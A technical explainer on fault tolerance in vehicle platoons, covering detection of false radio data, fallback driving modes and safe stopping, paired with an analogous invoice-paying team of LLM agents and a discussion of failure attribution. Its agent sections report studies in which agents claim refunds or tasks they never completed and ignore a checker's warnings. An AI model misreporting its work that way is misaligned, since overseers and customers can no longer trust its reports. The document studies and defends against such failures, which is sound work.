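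Some controllers go further and estimate the false part of a message so that they can subtract it. In *Resilient Interval Observer-Based Control for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control under FDI Attack* (2026), a simulated follower without this correction failed to keep a safe distance. With the correction, the gap shrank for a while but stayed safe. *Resilient Control of Switched Vehicle Platoons under False Data Injection Attacks* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) uses a separate observer for each radio link and proves that the platoon's errors stay bounded even if the false signal grows very large, as long as it changes at a limited rate. All these results come from simulations, where the researchers choose the noise and the vehicle model, so detection on a real road could be worse.

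### False alarms against delay

If a truck receives 10 messages a second, or 36,000 an hour, a detector that wrongly flags only 0.1% of valid messages will still raise about 36 false alarms an hour.

Requiring three flagged messages in a row makes false alarms much rarer. If the errors are independent, the chance that three given messages are all false alarms is $0.001^3$, or one in a billion. The truck then raises about 0.00004 false alarms an hour, or one in roughly three years of continuous driving. The requirement also delays detection by 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, because the first bad message can take up to 0.1 seconds to arrive and the third comes 0.2 seconds after it. In hard braking at 80 km/h, that delay uses up 4 to 7 metres of the gap.

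Detection takes longer when a fault only sometimes crosses the threshold. If each bad message has a 50% chance of being flagged, a test that requires one flag takes two messages on average, while a test that requires three flags in a row takes fourteen, or 1.4 seconds.

Errors are often not independent, because spray on the radar or a bad estimate of the truck's mass can affect many readings in a row. Suppose half of all false flags are immediately followed by another, while the overall rate stays at 0.1%. The 36 false flags an hour then come in about 18 runs, and a quarter of those runs reach three messages, so the truck raises four or five false alarms an hour. That is more than 100,000 times the rate for independent errors.

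Waiting for more messages helps only if the wait lasts longer than whatever is causing the false flags, and a dirty radar may give wrong readings for an hour. Comparing sensors that fail for different reasons usually works better. The designer should also record how long runs of false flags last on real roads before choosing how many consecutive flags to require.

### Attacks that stay below the threshold

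A threshold high enough to allow for noise also lets through false values of the same size. An attacker who stays below it never triggers the alarm, so a persistence test that counts alarms also misses the attack. Small errors can still add up. A steady acceleration error of 0.1 m/s² produces errors of 1 m/s in speed and 5 metres in distance after ten seconds.

Eslami and Pirani describe a more basic weakness in checks that rely on received data. In their model, each vehicle in a platoon compares its own state with the states its neighbours report, allowing for the planned spacing. Any mismatch is the residual, but false data that are consistent with each other leave no residual once the platoon has settled. In one simulation, the leader drove at about 20 m/s while its followers adopted the attacker's speed of about 10 m/s, and the residual did not reveal the attack. The check also gives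 false alarms while a healthy platoon is still moving into formation.

*A Unified Attack Detection Strategy for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) addresses false alarms with an envelope for the deviations expected while a platoon settles. In its simulation of a leader and six followers, the deviations stayed inside the envelope when there was no attack.

If some attacks will escape detection, the designer has to limit the harm they can do. One way is to restrict how a follower responds to messages. Eslami and Pirani found that when the controller assumes a maximum for the leader's control input, an attack that demands more becomes detectable. This limits how abruptly an attacker can change the platoon's speed, but not its final speed, since a gradual change can still bring it to 10 m/s. A minimum gap enforced using the follower's own radar gives a firmer limit. False messages could still slow the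 truck down, but could not by themselves reduce the gap below the minimum, provided the radar works correctly and the minimum leaves room to brake.

An attack that does less harm can also leave less evidence. In *Weather Data Spoofing Attacks on Rain-Adaptive Millimeter-Wave Frequency Selection* (2026), vehicles choose a radio frequency based on reported rainfall, and a detector compares the received signal with the signal expected for that rainfall. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the detection rate fell to 19% in rain of 10 mm an hour. The attack also did less damage in that rain, because detection and damage both depend on how much the rain weakens the signal. Real detection rates could be lower, since the detector and the simulator used the same rain model. This example is a reason to monitor, where possible, a quantity close to the harm, such as the gap between trucks.

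### Why an agent's wrong output raises no error

Software reports an error when it can't carry out a request, but not when the request or the answer is wrong. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) contrasts timeouts and malformed responses, which explicitly signal a failure, with answers that are well formed but outdated or unsupported. In its tests with wrong outputs, systems without a verification step returned unnoticed failures 13.2% to 17.6% of the time.

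The tools that agents use can also fail without reporting an error. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested 15 public research APIs, which programs use to query databases. Eleven answered at least one flawed request with a success code and a plausible but wrong result. Ten ignored a filter whose name was slightly wrong and counted all the records, which made one count 691 times too large.

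An agent may also claim a success that never happened. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 customer-service runs by agents from eight model families. In 45% of the failed airline tasks and 47–48% of the failed retail tasks, the agent claimed to have finished, for example by confirming a refund that was not in the database. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, the share was 3%. Independent checking may explain the difference, but Advani cautions that only one domain allowed it, with 15 cases.

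### Checking an agent's output

Format checks take little compute and catch missing fields or account numbers with the wrong check digits, but they catch few errors that look plausible. Dip and colleagues tried rules learned from clean responses, covering field types, value ranges and relations between fields. The rules flagged 3.5% of runs with a fault and 6.2% of runs without one.

Re-execution, or running the same step again, helps when a fault passes quickly. On tasks where only the first call failed, sending every call twice led to success in 60.4% of runs, compared with 47.6% for the main method Dip and colleagues propose. When the fault persisted, agents gave a wrong answer in 74.4% of runs with the second call and 74.0% without it. Sending calls twice also duplicated bookings, payments or messages 2.36 times per run.

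An independent source can expose an error that the first source would repeat. For the invoice team, that source is the protected register of suppliers' accounts. If no second source exists, asking the same source related questions may reveal a contradiction. For example, a supplier's paid and unpaid invoices should add up to its total, but a database that ignores the payment filter would report the same number, say 120, for all three.

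Dip and colleagues' method, SilentGuard, runs such tests automatically and withholds any count that fails. Across seven open models, it cut wrong answers under persistent faults from 74.0% to 1.7%. But it rarely found the right count, and in 95.8% of those runs the agent answered that it could not determine the number. That would be useful before a payment, but not for somebody who needs the figure. On six new kinds of fault, the test withheld 79 of 132 wrong counts and 43 of 84 correct ones. It cannot detect a faulty source if its wrong answers are consistent with each other.

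Measuring the finished work is another way to get evidence. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents that built computer-aided designs in a single attempt delivered 22 faulty designs out of 156 while claiming success. When they had to measure the design before claiming to be done, the number fell to 5, and 96.0% of their claims were right, up from 64.1%.

A second language model used as a checker, like the one Mallick and colleagues added to their orchestrator, depends heavily on the information it is given. Advani had five models judge transcripts for false claims of success. None scored above 0.65 on AUROC, a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, partly because the judges took confident closing statements as evidence of completion. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.83 on new tasks, but only 0.67 to 0.69 when it was trained on airline tasks and tested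 on retail tasks, or the reverse.

Advani also reports that, when each flagged 10% of runs for human review, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught only 13%. This comparison exaggerates the gap because, going by the reported precision figures, false successes made up about 45% of the judge's test runs but only about 7% of the classifier's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of its runs could have caught only about 22% of the false successes among them.

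A judge detects faults much better when it has evidence. When Dip and colleagues gave a judge the results of the extra database queries, it flagged 82.4% of runs with a fault and 13.9% of runs without one. With a judge that lacked those results, 70.8% of answers were still wrong even when the system blocked everything the judge rejected.

Ordinary code can also check an action before it takes effect. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested checks that block a shell command or code edit when its target is uncertain. One check had a recall of 95.8% with 7.0% false positives.

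| Check | Faulty cases flagged | Sound cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Learned format rules (Dip and colleagues) | 3.5% | 6.2% |
| Same call sent twice (Dip and colleagues) | No fewer wrong answers under persistent faults | Not reported |
| Related queries, new kinds of fault (Dip and colleagues) | 60% of wrong counts | 51% of correct counts, all from a faulty service |
| Judge shown the extra queries (Dip and colleagues) | 82.4% | 13.9% |
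| Word-frequency classifier, flagging 10% of runs (Advani) | 72% | About 5%, calculated from its precision |
| Check before an action (Althoubi) | 95.8% | 7.0% |

These rates come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. At a given false-alarm rate, the number of false alarms grows with the number of sound cases. If the judge's rates applied to the 40 invoices, it would flag at least two of the three bad ones and about five good ones, which a person could check in a few minutes. With three bad invoices among 4,000, it would flag over 550 good ones.

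### When agents ignore the warning

Detecting an error does not help if the agents ignore it. Wang and colleagues found that 72% of 95 failed multi-agent runs contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the evidence. These percentages are rough because a language model made the judgements, and the study did not measure its agreement with human annotators.

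Experiments by Dip and colleagues support the same conclusion. When their judge only gave advice, agents still reported the suspect count in 77.4% of the runs the judge had flagged, and 71.2% of all answers under faults were wrong. When the software that runs the tool calls withheld the flagged counts, the share of wrong answers fell to 6.1%.

Stronger models do not reliably solve the problem. A plain warning cut GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3%, but it also reduced its correct answers on fault-free tasks from 98.6% to 77.8%. GPT-5.6 Luna gave wrong answers in 63.2% of faulty runs with the warning and 59.0% without it. The invoice team's payment software should therefore hold a flagged payment, whatever the payer agent decides.

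## Falling back to a safer mode while the plan is broken

When a truck notices that messages from the truck ahead are missing or doubtful, it needs another way to drive. Engineers prepare for this with an ordered list of modes, each needing less from other members than the last. A truck might start with data from both the leader and the truck ahead, then use only data from the truck ahead, and finally rely on its own radar alone. Each step down uses more fuel and road space. Engineers call this graceful degradation, because the group loses performance in steps but keeps working.

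### The spacing rule and the control law

A truck that changes mode also needs a different distance to the truck ahead. Ploeg, Semsar-Kazerooni and colleagues (2015), in *Graceful Degradation of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, calculated how much more room a vehicle needs when it loses its radio link. Their vehicles keep a desired distance of

$$d_r = r + hv$$

where $r$ is the distance at standstill, $h$ is the time gap and $v$ is the follower's own speed. With $r = 2$ metres and a time gap of 0.6 seconds, a truck at 22.2 m/s should stay 15.3 metres behind the one ahead.

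The spacing error $e$ is the measured distance minus the desired one. Under CACC, vehicle $i$ computes its commanded acceleration $u_i$ from

$$h\,\dot u_i = -u_i + k_p e_i + k_d \dot e_i + u_{i-1}$$

The gains $k_p$ and $k_d$ set how strongly the vehicle responds to the error and its rate of change, both of which it gets from its own sensors. Only the last term, $u_{i-1}$, which is the acceleration the vehicle ahead has just commanded, arrives by radio.

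If the spacing is right, the error terms vanish and the follower copies the command of the vehicle ahead, smoothed over roughly $h$ seconds. If the leader commands 2 m/s² of braking, a follower with a 0.6-second time gap commands about 1.3 m/s² after 0.6 seconds and almost the full 2 m/s² after two seconds. If the vehicles are identical and the radio has no delay, this keeps the spacing error at zero.

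To test for string stability, suppose the leader's speed rises and falls in a steady rhythm of frequency $\omega$. The platoon is string-stable if no follower's acceleration swings more widely than that of the vehicle ahead, whatever the rhythm:

$$|\Gamma_i(j\omega)| = \frac{|a_i(j\omega)|}{|a_{i-1}(j\omega)|} \le 1 \quad \text{for every } \omega$$

Without radio delay, this ratio is $1/\sqrt{1 + h^2\omega^2}$, which is below 1 for any positive time gap. Delay makes the condition harder to meet. With the short delay of a working radio link, Ploeg and colleagues found a minimum string-stable time gap of 0.25 seconds.

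If the radio term is lost and not replaced, the controller becomes a form of ACC. The follower then reacts late and, if the time gap $h$ is too short, has to brake harder than the leader did. For slow changes in speed at frequency $\omega$, the square of the ratio of the follower's braking to the leader's is approximately $1 + (2/k_p - h^2)\,\omega^2$, so the time gap must be at least $\sqrt{2/k_p}$. Ploeg's group recommends $k_p = 0.2$, which gives a minimum of 3.16 seconds, the same as they report for ACC.

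### Replacing the radio with an estimate

Their fallback keeps the control law but replaces the missing term, the acceleration of the vehicle ahead, with an estimate. The follower calculates this estimate from its own radar and motion, as in the comparison of radio and radar described in the section on detection. It limits noise with a Kalman filter, a type of observer that here assumes the acceleration varies at random but not instantly.

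The estimate is always somewhat late because the radar can only measure what the vehicle ahead has already done, whereas the radio transmits what it is about to do. The minimum time gap therefore rises to 1.23 seconds, much more than CACC needs but far less than 3.16 seconds.

A link can also become slow without failing. As the delay grows, CACC needs a longer time gap to stay string stable, and at a delay of 0.44 seconds it needs as long a gap as the fallback. Ploeg and colleagues propose switching to the fallback at this delay, because beyond it the radar estimate is more useful than the late messages. A truck following at a time gap of 0.6 seconds loses string stability much earlier, at a delay of roughly 0.1 seconds by a calculation with the same gains. It should start to widen its gap then, even though CACC is still the better controller.

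Ploeg and colleagues also tested the fallback on the road with three cars, and it came noticeably closer to string stability than ACC did. Only two of the cars were following, so the test can't show much about how a disturbance develops down a longer line. Loaded trucks also respond more slowly than cars, so their minimum gaps may be larger.

The ACC figure depends heavily on the controller's design. *Characterization of Transient Communication Outages into States to Enable Autonomous Fault Tolerance* (Hasan, Girs and Uhlemann) simulated a different ACC controller that was string-stable at 1.2 seconds. The last of seven vehicles lagged at least one full five-second cycle behind the leader's changes of speed, but the changes did not grow as they passed down the line. The fallback's large advantage is over the same controller without its radio term, so a designer who can install a separate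 ACC controller may gain much less from the fallback.

### From a short gap to a long one

The follower switches controllers immediately but takes time to increase its distance from the truck ahead. Suppose the trucks are driving at 22.2 m/s with a time gap of 0.6 seconds when the radio fails, and the follower opens the gap by driving 1 m/s slower than the truck ahead. The distances below leave out $r$, which is the same in every mode.

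| Mode | Time gap | Distance at 22.2 m/s | Extra distance | Time to open the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACC, as driven | 0.6 s | 13 m | – | – |
| Fallback with radar estimate | 1.23 s | 27 m | 14 m | 14 s |
| ACC without the estimate | 3.16 s | 70 m | 57 m | 57 s |

A speed difference of 2 m/s would halve these times, but traffic behind the platoon would have to slow down more. In a platoon of three, if both following trucks open their gaps at once, the last truck drives 2 m/s slower than the leader because the truck ahead of it is also dropping back. Once the gaps are open, the platoon is 28 metres longer with the fallback and 114 metres longer with ACC.

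Until the gap is open, the truck is driving closer than its new controller's minimum gap for string stability, but that alone does not cause a crash. With ACC at a 0.6-second gap and gains of $k_p = 0.2$ and $k_d = 0.7$, a slow oscillation grows by at most about a fifth from one truck to the next. The second follower could therefore brake up to about 45% harder than the leader, which is uncomfortable but manageable in gentle driving. The problem would be much worse in a line of ten trucks because the growth compounds with each truck.

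The main danger is hard braking, and the main protection is automatic emergency braking based on the follower's own radar. If this system starts to brake half a second after the leader and both trucks brake equally hard, the follower loses 11 metres of its 15.3-metre gap (with $r = 2$ metres) and stops in time. If the leader can brake at 6 m/s² and the follower at only 5 m/s², the follower needs another 8 metres and hits the leader. By driving 1 m/s slower than the leader, the follower can widen the gap by the missing 4 metres in about four seconds.

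The risk in these first seconds is another reason to drop back on weak evidence. The platoon can shorten the risky period by putting the trucks with the weakest brakes in front, or remove the mismatch by limiting every truck to the braking rate of the weakest. The leader also detects when the follower's messages stop, and can then avoid braking hard unless it must.

### When to move down and when to move back up

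Ploeg and colleagues dealt with a link whose delay changes slowly. Real links also drop messages irregularly, and a truck that gave up CACC at every lost message would hardly ever use it. Hasan and colleagues therefore grade each link as good, fair or poor by how many messages it loses in a row. They rejected the more common measure, the share of messages delivered, because an average can hide an outage. At ten messages a second, a link that delivers 99% of its messages over a minute may still have lost six in a row, a gap of 0.6 seconds.

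Each vehicle monitors two links, one to the leader and one to the vehicle in front, and chooses among five modes. The distances are for 100 km/h.

| Mode | Link to the vehicle in front | Link to the leader | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon controller | Good | Good | 5 m |
| Platoon controller, wider gap | Good | Fair | 6.25 m |
| CACC | Good | Poor | 15.9 m |
| CACC, wider gap | Fair | Any | 19.9 m |
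| ACC | Poor | Any | 35.4 m |

The platoon controller keeps a fixed distance at every speed and needs data from both the leader and the vehicle in front. CACC does not need the leader's data, and ACC needs no messages at all. In the two modes with wider gaps, a vehicle can handle a short outage by increasing its distance by 25%, which disturbs the vehicles behind it less than switching controllers would.

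Each vehicle decides for itself, so the second vehicle can follow at 5 metres while the last one, which is farthest from the leader and has the weakest signal, is already using adaptive cruise control (ACC). The vehicles must agree on the thresholds and distances before they set off. When the aims conflict, the order of priority is safety, string stability, then fuel.

Hasan and colleagues tested the scheme in a simulation of seven vehicles at 100 km/h, with 400 other vehicles crowding the radio channel and a leader whose speed varied. When all the vehicles kept using the platoon controller with 5-metre gaps, the last one crashed in three of five runs. When the vehicles could switch between modes, there were no collisions with any of the 13 pairs of thresholds tested.

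The thresholds affected how smoothly the vehicles drove. When a link was rated "fair" after one or two lost messages and "poor" after three, the last vehicles changed mode constantly and their gaps swung between 10 and 15 metres, which wastes fuel and disturbs the vehicles behind. Waiting for two to four lost messages before "fair" and five or six before "poor" mostly avoided this, but delayed the reaction by 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, or 6 to 8 metres of travel at that speed.

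A vehicle checks every 0.1 seconds whether it can return to a higher mode. When a vehicle in ACC receives a message from the vehicle in front and the link improves to fair, it switches to CACC with the wider gap. If the link is good at the next check, it switches to normal CACC, even if it has still received no messages from the leader. It can return to the platoon controller only when the leader's messages resume as well.

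This is quick compared with the roughly 20 seconds a vehicle needs to close up from 35 to 16 metres at a speed difference of 1 m/s. A stricter rule for moving up than for moving down would make sense, for example five seconds without a lost message, because the vehicle will be too close if the link fails again after it closes up.

Neither a heartbeat nor a count of lost messages shows whether the data is true, so if a compromised truck sends false data on time, its followers would stay in the mode that relies on that truck most. A detector of false data must therefore also be able to force a lower mode, and a run of messages arriving on time should not be enough for the followers to leave that mode.

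An obstacle may appear while the vehicles are in different modes. For this case, Hasan and colleagues designed a braking procedure in which the leader brakes softly, at 2 or 3 m/s², and broadcasts a time at which all vehicles will brake fully. Vehicles that receive the broadcast also brake softly until then, except the last, which brakes fully at once because no platoon member is behind it. A vehicle that misses the broadcast has time to detect the soft braking on its radar.

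The wait before full braking is 0.43 seconds for the platoon controller and 1.12 seconds for CACC and ACC. From 100 km/h, with soft braking at 3 m/s² and full braking at 8 m/s², the wait adds about 7 metres to the leader's stopping distance with the platoon controller and about 18 metres with CACC or ACC. The procedure protects the vehicles from hitting each other, but the leader stops closer to the obstacle.

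### Discarding false data or correcting them

All these modes stop using bad data. If an attacker is altering messages, the follower could instead estimate the error, subtract it and stay in the better mode. Eslami and Yu, whose observers for each radio link appear in the detection section, show how this can work.

Each sender runs its own position, speed and acceleration through a small filter and transmits the filter's output along with the original data. The filter alternates between two settings on a schedule that sender and receiver share. In a simplified version, the filter multiplies the speed by 1 in one setting and by 2 in the other. Suppose the true speed is 20 m/s, and the attacker adds 3 to the speed and 1 to the filter's output:

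1. In the first setting, the receiver gets a speed of 23 and an output of 21. The output is 2 less than the expected 23.
2. In the second setting, it gets 23 and 41. The output is 5 less than the expected 46.
3. The shortfall has grown by 3 because the multiplier grew by 1, so the error in the speed must be 3. The receiver subtracts it and gets 20.

With one setting, the receiver would have only one equation for two unknown errors. The second setting provides the other equation, but only if the errors stay nearly the same while the filter switches, which takes 0.3 to 0.4 seconds in the simulations. The correction removes a constant error completely but leaves a remainder if the error changes, and the proven limit on that remainder is proportional to how fast the error can change.

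Eslami and Yu simulated a leader and seven followers at 20 m/s with a normal distance of 29 metres, and attacked all seven links at once.

| Attack on every link | Smallest distance with correction | Without correction |
|---|---|---|
| Slow oscillation in the reported position, about 20 m either way | 25.9 m | 3.6 m |
| Position error growing by about 0.35 m every second | 25.9 m | 13.3 m |

The figures without correction probably overstate the danger to an ordinary platoon, because the followers in this model get even the position of the vehicle ahead by radio. The vehicles of Ploeg and colleagues measure the distance by radar, so they would detect that it was shrinking.

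The main alternative is to discard suspicious data, as the W-MSR filter does for groups of robots. Eslami and Yu compared their correction method with a platoon controller that discards data. In that controller, each follower listens to up to three vehicles ahead, drops the report that deviates most and averages the rest. With the same constant error on every link, the smallest distance was 9.4 metres with discarding and 25.83 metres with correction.

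The test favours correction in two ways. Discarding works only if enough honest reports remain, and here there were none, as Eslami and Yu point out. The error was also constant, which is the easiest kind to estimate. Discarding might well do better if an attacker controlled one link out of three and changed the error quickly, but they did not test this.

Correction requires the sender and receiver to have synchronised clocks and a secret starting value for the schedule. The analysis leaves out message delays and losses, so the system still needs one of the lower modes when a link is jammed.

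More importantly, the method depends on an honest sender. A compromised truck can feed a false speed into its own filter. The output will then match that speed in both settings, so the receiver finds nothing to subtract. An outsider who learned the filter and its schedule could do the same with a copy of the filter. The method therefore protects against tampering with data sent between two sound trucks. Digital signatures would also expose such tampering, but they would leave the follower without usable data, while correction lets it carry on. If the sender is compromised, the follower still has to fall back on its own sensors.

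### Where to stop

If even the lowest driving mode is no longer safe, the truck has to stop somewhere. ENSEMBLE, the European project that demonstrated a platoon of seven trucks, analysed this problem for a future platoon in which only the lead truck has a driver and the time gaps between trucks shrink to as little as 0.3 seconds. *Final version Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment and Functional Safety Concept* (Pezzano, Dhurjati et al., 2022) specifies what such a platoon must do when a part fails. The project did not build this platoon, so the requirements are based on engineering judgement rather than test results.

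In this design, each truck sends its path to the truck behind it. The follower must be able to validate that path independently by checking that the values lie within the range it observes and that the truck ahead is in the lane it reports. Pezzano and colleagues make each truck responsible for its own safety, so a false path should not be able to steer a properly working truck into an accident.

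If the path is missing, too inaccurate or impossible to confirm, the safe state is a stop on the hard shoulder. The follower can do this without help because its sensors, steering and brakes still work. Stopping in the lane would be simpler, but it would put an unexpected obstacle in front of other drivers. A car travelling at 100 km/h, 100 metres behind a truck, would catch up in 18 seconds if the truck were moving at 80 km/h, but in 3.6 seconds if it were standing still.

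Even a brief loss of the path can lead to a bad manoeuvre. Pezzano and colleagues describe a following truck in a platoon that loses the path during a lane change. The truck might then return to its old lane and stop, possibly in front of the roadworks that the platoon was changing lanes to avoid.

Stopping in the lane is sometimes right. Hasan and colleagues define the safe state after emergency braking as a platoon at a standstill, with no collisions and the leader short of the obstacle. In that case the road ahead is blocked, and driving on would be worse. After a radio fault the road is usually clear, so the truck can take the time to reach the shoulder. A tunnel or a bridge may not have a shoulder, so the truck must also be able to drive on alone to the next safe place.

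Some faults leave no lower mode to fall back on. Every mode needs brakes, and a driverless follower has nobody on board to take over if they fail. The only safe state Pezzano and colleagues list for a braking failure is restored braking, which may require a second braking system. The designer should therefore identify the parts that every mode needs and provide spares for them, because no change of mode can make up for their loss.

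### Safer modes for a team of agents

The same approach suggests an ordered list of modes for the invoice team, though for agents this is an argument by analogy and not a tested result. Each mode takes less from the suspect reader agent than the one before:

| Mode | What the team still takes from the reader | What the team can do |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Supplier, account number and amount | Pay all invoices |
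| Registered accounts only | Supplier and amount | Pay small sums to accounts on the protected register |
| Payments on hold | Drafts for checking | Prepare the schedule and the report, but send no money |
| Without the reader | Nothing | Pay urgent invoices that a person has read |

On the first alarm, the team should go straight to the third mode, in which the payment software holds payments while all work that can be undone continues.

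Reducing agents' permissions limits the effect of a wrong action, as a longer gap does for trucks. The agent that reads invoices may keep the right to open them but lose the right to write to the shared records, and the agent that pays them can be given read-only access to the bank. Whoever runs the system should make these changes in the tools and accounts themselves, because a compromised agent can ignore an instruction to hold back. The software that makes the changes must not depend on the agents either.

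Parts of the plan that don't depend on the reader can continue. The orchestrator follows the causal links forward from everything the reader has produced and holds whatever they lead to. This puts all 40 payments on hold, but a tax report based on last year's accounts can continue. The links in the plan may be incomplete, however. If the reader could write to notes that all the agents use, its errors may have affected tasks with no formal link to it, so the orchestrator should treat shared notes as a link too.

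Agents also need safe places to stop. If the payer stops after sending a payment but before recording it, the next agent may pay the same invoice again. A safe pause blocks only new payments and lets the payer finish recording those it has already sent. The designer has to mark these stopping points in advance, and for some tasks they are far apart. An agent moving a customer database to a new server may do less harm by completing the move under supervision than by leaving half the records on each server.

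Eslami and Yu correct false truck data while continuing to use them, but the team can rarely do the same here. A false speed is the true speed plus an error that changes gradually, whereas the supplier's account number can't be worked out from the attacker's. The team has to discard the false number and get the right one from another source.

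## Finding which member and which step caused the failure

Suppose a supplier tells the office that it never received payment for an invoice. The bank's records show that the payer agent sent the money to an account the supplier has never used. The payer made the wrong payment, but it may have followed its instructions exactly.

### From the wrong payment back to its source

An investigator can trace the account number back through the plan, comparing what each agent received with what it produced:

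1. The payer received account B from the payment schedule and paid account B.
2. The scheduler received a record with account B, added a date and put account B in the schedule.
3. The reader received an invoice that shows account A and wrote account B in the record.

The number changed at the reader. Replacing the payer would not have helped, because the new payer would have received the same record. The failure appeared at the payer only because a payment is the first result that anyone outside the team checks.

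In the failed multi-agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the fault typically entered 18% of the way through a run and became visible much later. *CoLFA* (2026) therefore treats closeness to the final output as an incomplete guide to which steps to check. The earliest odd step isn't always the source of the failure either, since another agent may have corrected that error before it did any harm.

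### The smallest set of faulty actions

Model-based diagnosis turns this search into a logical problem. Son, Yeoh and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Planning and Diagnosis with Commonsense Reasoning*, set out the standard version. It needs a description of how the system works when sound ($SD$), a list of components that could fail ($Comps$) and a set of observations ($Obs$). A diagnosis is a set of components $\Delta$ for which

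$$SD \cup Obs \cup \{ab(c) : c \in \Delta\} \cup \{\neg ab(c) : c \in Comps \setminus \Delta\}$$

contains no contradiction, where $ab(c)$ means that component $c$ is abnormal. In other words, if everything in $\Delta$ is faulty and everything else is sound, the observations make sense. A diagnosis is minimal if no smaller part of it would also explain them.

The components of a plan are its actions. An action is faulty if it did not have its intended effect even though everything it needed was in place. If a robot can't collect a parcel because nobody delivered it, the robot's action is not faulty.

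For the invoice, let $x$ be the account on the document, $r$ the one in the reader's record, $s$ the one in the schedule and $p$ the one that received the money. If all the agents are sound, $r = x$, $s = r$ and $p = s$. The investigator has observed $x = A$ and $p = B$, so at least one action is faulty. The three minimal diagnoses are {read}, {schedule} and {pay}. Blaming both the reader and the scheduler would also fit the observations, but that set isn't minimal.

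The investigator opens the schedule and finds $s = B$. This clears the payer and leaves two equally good explanations, {read} and {schedule}. If the reader's stored record contains B, the reader is at fault, and if it contains A, the scheduler is. Checking the payment date wouldn't help, because the date would be the same under both explanations. In a chain of 100 copying steps, checking the middle step and halving the range each time would find the source in seven checks, provided only one step changed the number.

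A diagnosis can be no better than the description of the system it relies on. A forged invoice, for example, already contains the wrong account before any agent acts, so no action is faulty. Son and colleagues note that planners leave out facts everybody takes for granted, such as a road not being flooded. Their method adds these facts during diagnosis, so it can find causes outside the agents' actions. In the invoice example, one such fact would be that the document is genuine.

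### When to act before the diagnosis is complete

An extra observation takes time, and sometimes the group should not wait for it. For example, when the delivery robot fails to leave the cabinet with its parcel, a low battery and an overheated engine explain the failure equally well in Micalizio's simplified model of the drive. The robot can't observe either condition directly, so it would need a temperature reading to tell them apart.

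Some actions work under both explanations. In this model, an empty robot reaches the desk under either fault, so it can put the parcel back and clear the cabinet immediately. The invoice team can likewise hold its payments before it knows whether the reader or the scheduler is at fault.

The cause matters more for deciding who delivers the parcel. Suppose an overheated engine and a low battery are equally likely. The engine would cool in 10 minutes, the battery would take hours to charge, and another robot could deliver the parcel in 15 minutes.

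- If the group waits for the engine to cool, the delay is 10 minutes if the engine was the problem. If the battery was the problem, it is 25 minutes, because the other robot starts late. The average is 17.5 minutes.
- If the group sends the other robot at once, the delay is always 15 minutes.
- If the group knew the cause, it could choose the better option each time, and the average delay would be 12.5 minutes.

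The temperature reading is therefore worth waiting for only if it takes less than 2.5 minutes.

### Diagnosis when no member sees the whole plan

The investigator could read every agent's records, but trucks or robots may know only about their own actions. Son and colleagues designed a decentralised method for this situation, in which the members find the cause by asking each other:

1. When an agent's action fails, the agent checks whether everything the action needed was in place. If so, its own action is faulty.
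2. If something was missing, the agent asks the agents it can reach why.
3. An agent that knows the reason names the agent responsible. One that doesn't know passes the question on.
4. The answer returns along the same route, and the agents along it store the answer in case somebody else asks.

In the main test, truck 2 fails to load two parcels in its city. An airplane later finds nothing to load at the airport and asks both trucks. Truck 2 replies that its loading and unloading failed. Truck 1 is waiting in the destination city and can contact only the airplane. When the parcels don't arrive, it asks the airplane and learns that the airplane's loading and unloading failed.

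That is true, but truck 1 identifies the wrong source of the failure. The airplane already had truck 2's explanation and could have passed it on. Each agent should therefore include the cause of the reported failure in its answer, if it knows the cause.

The method guarantees that the agent asking will find the faulty one, but only if a chain of working links connects all the agents and the faulty agent answers truthfully. A broken truck may well report its own failure, but an attacker who has compromised a truck has good reason to make it hide the fault. The researchers tested the method in small simulations, adding up to three errors themselves.

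### Attribution in teams of LLM agents

Teams of LLM agents rarely have an exact description of what each action needs and produces, so finding the cause of a failure usually starts with a log of the run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark to test how well language models can find the cause from such logs. It contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The model must name the responsible agent and the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

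Three experts divided the logs among themselves and labelled them. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, discussed those until they agreed, and then checked each other's work. This took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per log.

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using GPT-4o to find the agent and step that caused a failure. Giving it the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Showing it one step at a time until it found a mistake worked best for finding the exact step, but was right only 14.2% of the time. Picking a step at random would have been right 19% of the time on the short logs and 4% on the long ones.

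The Who&When labels are open to dispute. In 37 of the 88 runs that Wang and colleagues examined, their language-model annotator placed the origin of the fault before the labelled step, usually because the plan already contained the wrong assumption. They also scanned the raw logs and found 25 runs in which a content filter stopped the orchestrator and the surrounding software then printed an answer that no agent had produced. In 21 of these, the label names an agent other than the orchestrator as the cause.

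### Has the gap closed by 2026?

The gap has narrowed but not closed on failures that arose naturally. On Who&When, *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 72.3% accuracy in identifying the responsible agent and 52.7% in identifying the exact step. The method uses a language model to work out which earlier steps each step took information from. It then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects.

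In one example, an agent retrieves a correct table of film rankings at step 12. Another agent overlooks a film in the table at step 16, and at step 19 the team reports five matches instead of six. The method correctly identifies step 16 as the cause, because the table was still correct when the second agent received it.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also traces how errors spread, and searches separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. Better base models explain only part of the improvement since 2025. When Deng and colleagues gave three newer models the whole log at once, exact-step accuracy was still only 14.7% to 17.9%.

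| Method | Failures | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best result for each measure | Natural (Who&When) | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues, calculated from two subsets | Natural (Who&When) | 69.0% | 44.6% |
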